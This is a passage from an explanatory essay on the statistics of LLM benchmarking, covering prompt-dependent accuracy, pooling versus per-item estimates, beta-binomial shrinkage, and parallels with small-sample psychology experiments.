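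The same model can score very differently on different versions of a task. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley tested GPT-4, now an old model, on simple tasks such as counting the elements of a list. Its accuracy depended on the wording of the question, the length of the list, what it had to count and what share of the list those elements made up. The differences were far larger than chance could explain. Changing the wording might have changed the method GPT-4 used, but accuracy alone could not show whether it did.

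A strategy can also change without affecting the score. One version of a model might answer 17 × 24 from memory and the next might calculate it, and both would always be right. To detect the change, a researcher would need questions on which memory and calculation give different results, such as products too rare to have been memorised.

### When pooling is the better choice

Analysing each unit separately leaves less data for each estimate, and whether the separate estimates are still more accurate than the overall average depends on *σ*², *μ* and the number of runs per item, *R*. Using the overall average to estimate one item's success rate gives an expected squared error of about *σ*². Using only the *R* runs on that item gives an error of about *μ*/*R*. If success rates are centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, *σ*² is 0.01 and *μ* is 0.24, so the overall average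 is the better estimate until each item has more than 24 runs. For GPT-4.1 on Zhou and colleagues' problems, *σ*² was 0.19 and *μ* was 0.05, so even one run on a problem was a better estimate than the overall average.

A compromise is to base each estimate partly on the group's results. In a beta-binomial model, the estimate for an item with *s* successes in *n* runs is (*s* + *α*)/(*n* + *α* + *β*). If *α* and *β* are both 5, an item that passes all five runs gets an estimate of 67%, because those values put most items near 50%. With GPT-4.1's values, it gets 98%. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, used a hierarchical model that also groups similar prompts, and report that it reduced errors by 4% to 73% on tests of how well models withstand adversarial prompts. The accuracy of the estimates still depends on the assumed distribution.

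Psychologists face the same choice when deciding whether to test a few people thoroughly or many briefly. Smith and Little simulated a response-time experiment in which some people had an interaction between two factors and others did not. Each person completed 400 trials per condition. When all four people in a group had the interaction, the group average almost always revealed it. If even one of the four lacked it, the group analysis detected it only about 30% of the time, although separate tests of the people who had it still detected it more than 90% of the time. In much larger groups, the average became as sensitive as the individual tests, but it still did not show that people differed.

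Smith and Little therefore treat each person in a small study as a replication of the experiment. If ten out of twelve people show an effect, the two who don't are also informative. But they accept that larger samples are better when researchers can collect only a little data from each person, when taking part changes the behaviour under study, or when the aim is to describe a population. They also cite Cohen, Sanborn and Shiffrin's work on models of forgetting and categorisation. With few trials per person, fitting a model to the group's data often recovered the true values better than fitting it to each individual's, because averaging removed so much noise. Averaging response-time distributions can be nearly harmless. Different people's distributions often have much the same shape apart from a shift and a stretch, and researchers who average them point by point usually reach the same conclusions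 as they do from individuals' data.

Some decisions don't require knowing the strategy. Suppose a company plans to give a model 10,000 customer requests, with one attempt at each, and every failure costs the same. The average success rate is enough to calculate the expected cost, whether the model uses one method or five, provided the test has the same mix of questions as the company's requests. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that biology dominates the science benchmark ARC-Easy, so its average would be a poor guide for a company whose customers ask mostly about physics. The average is also not enough if the company allows retries, because success within several attempts depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty.
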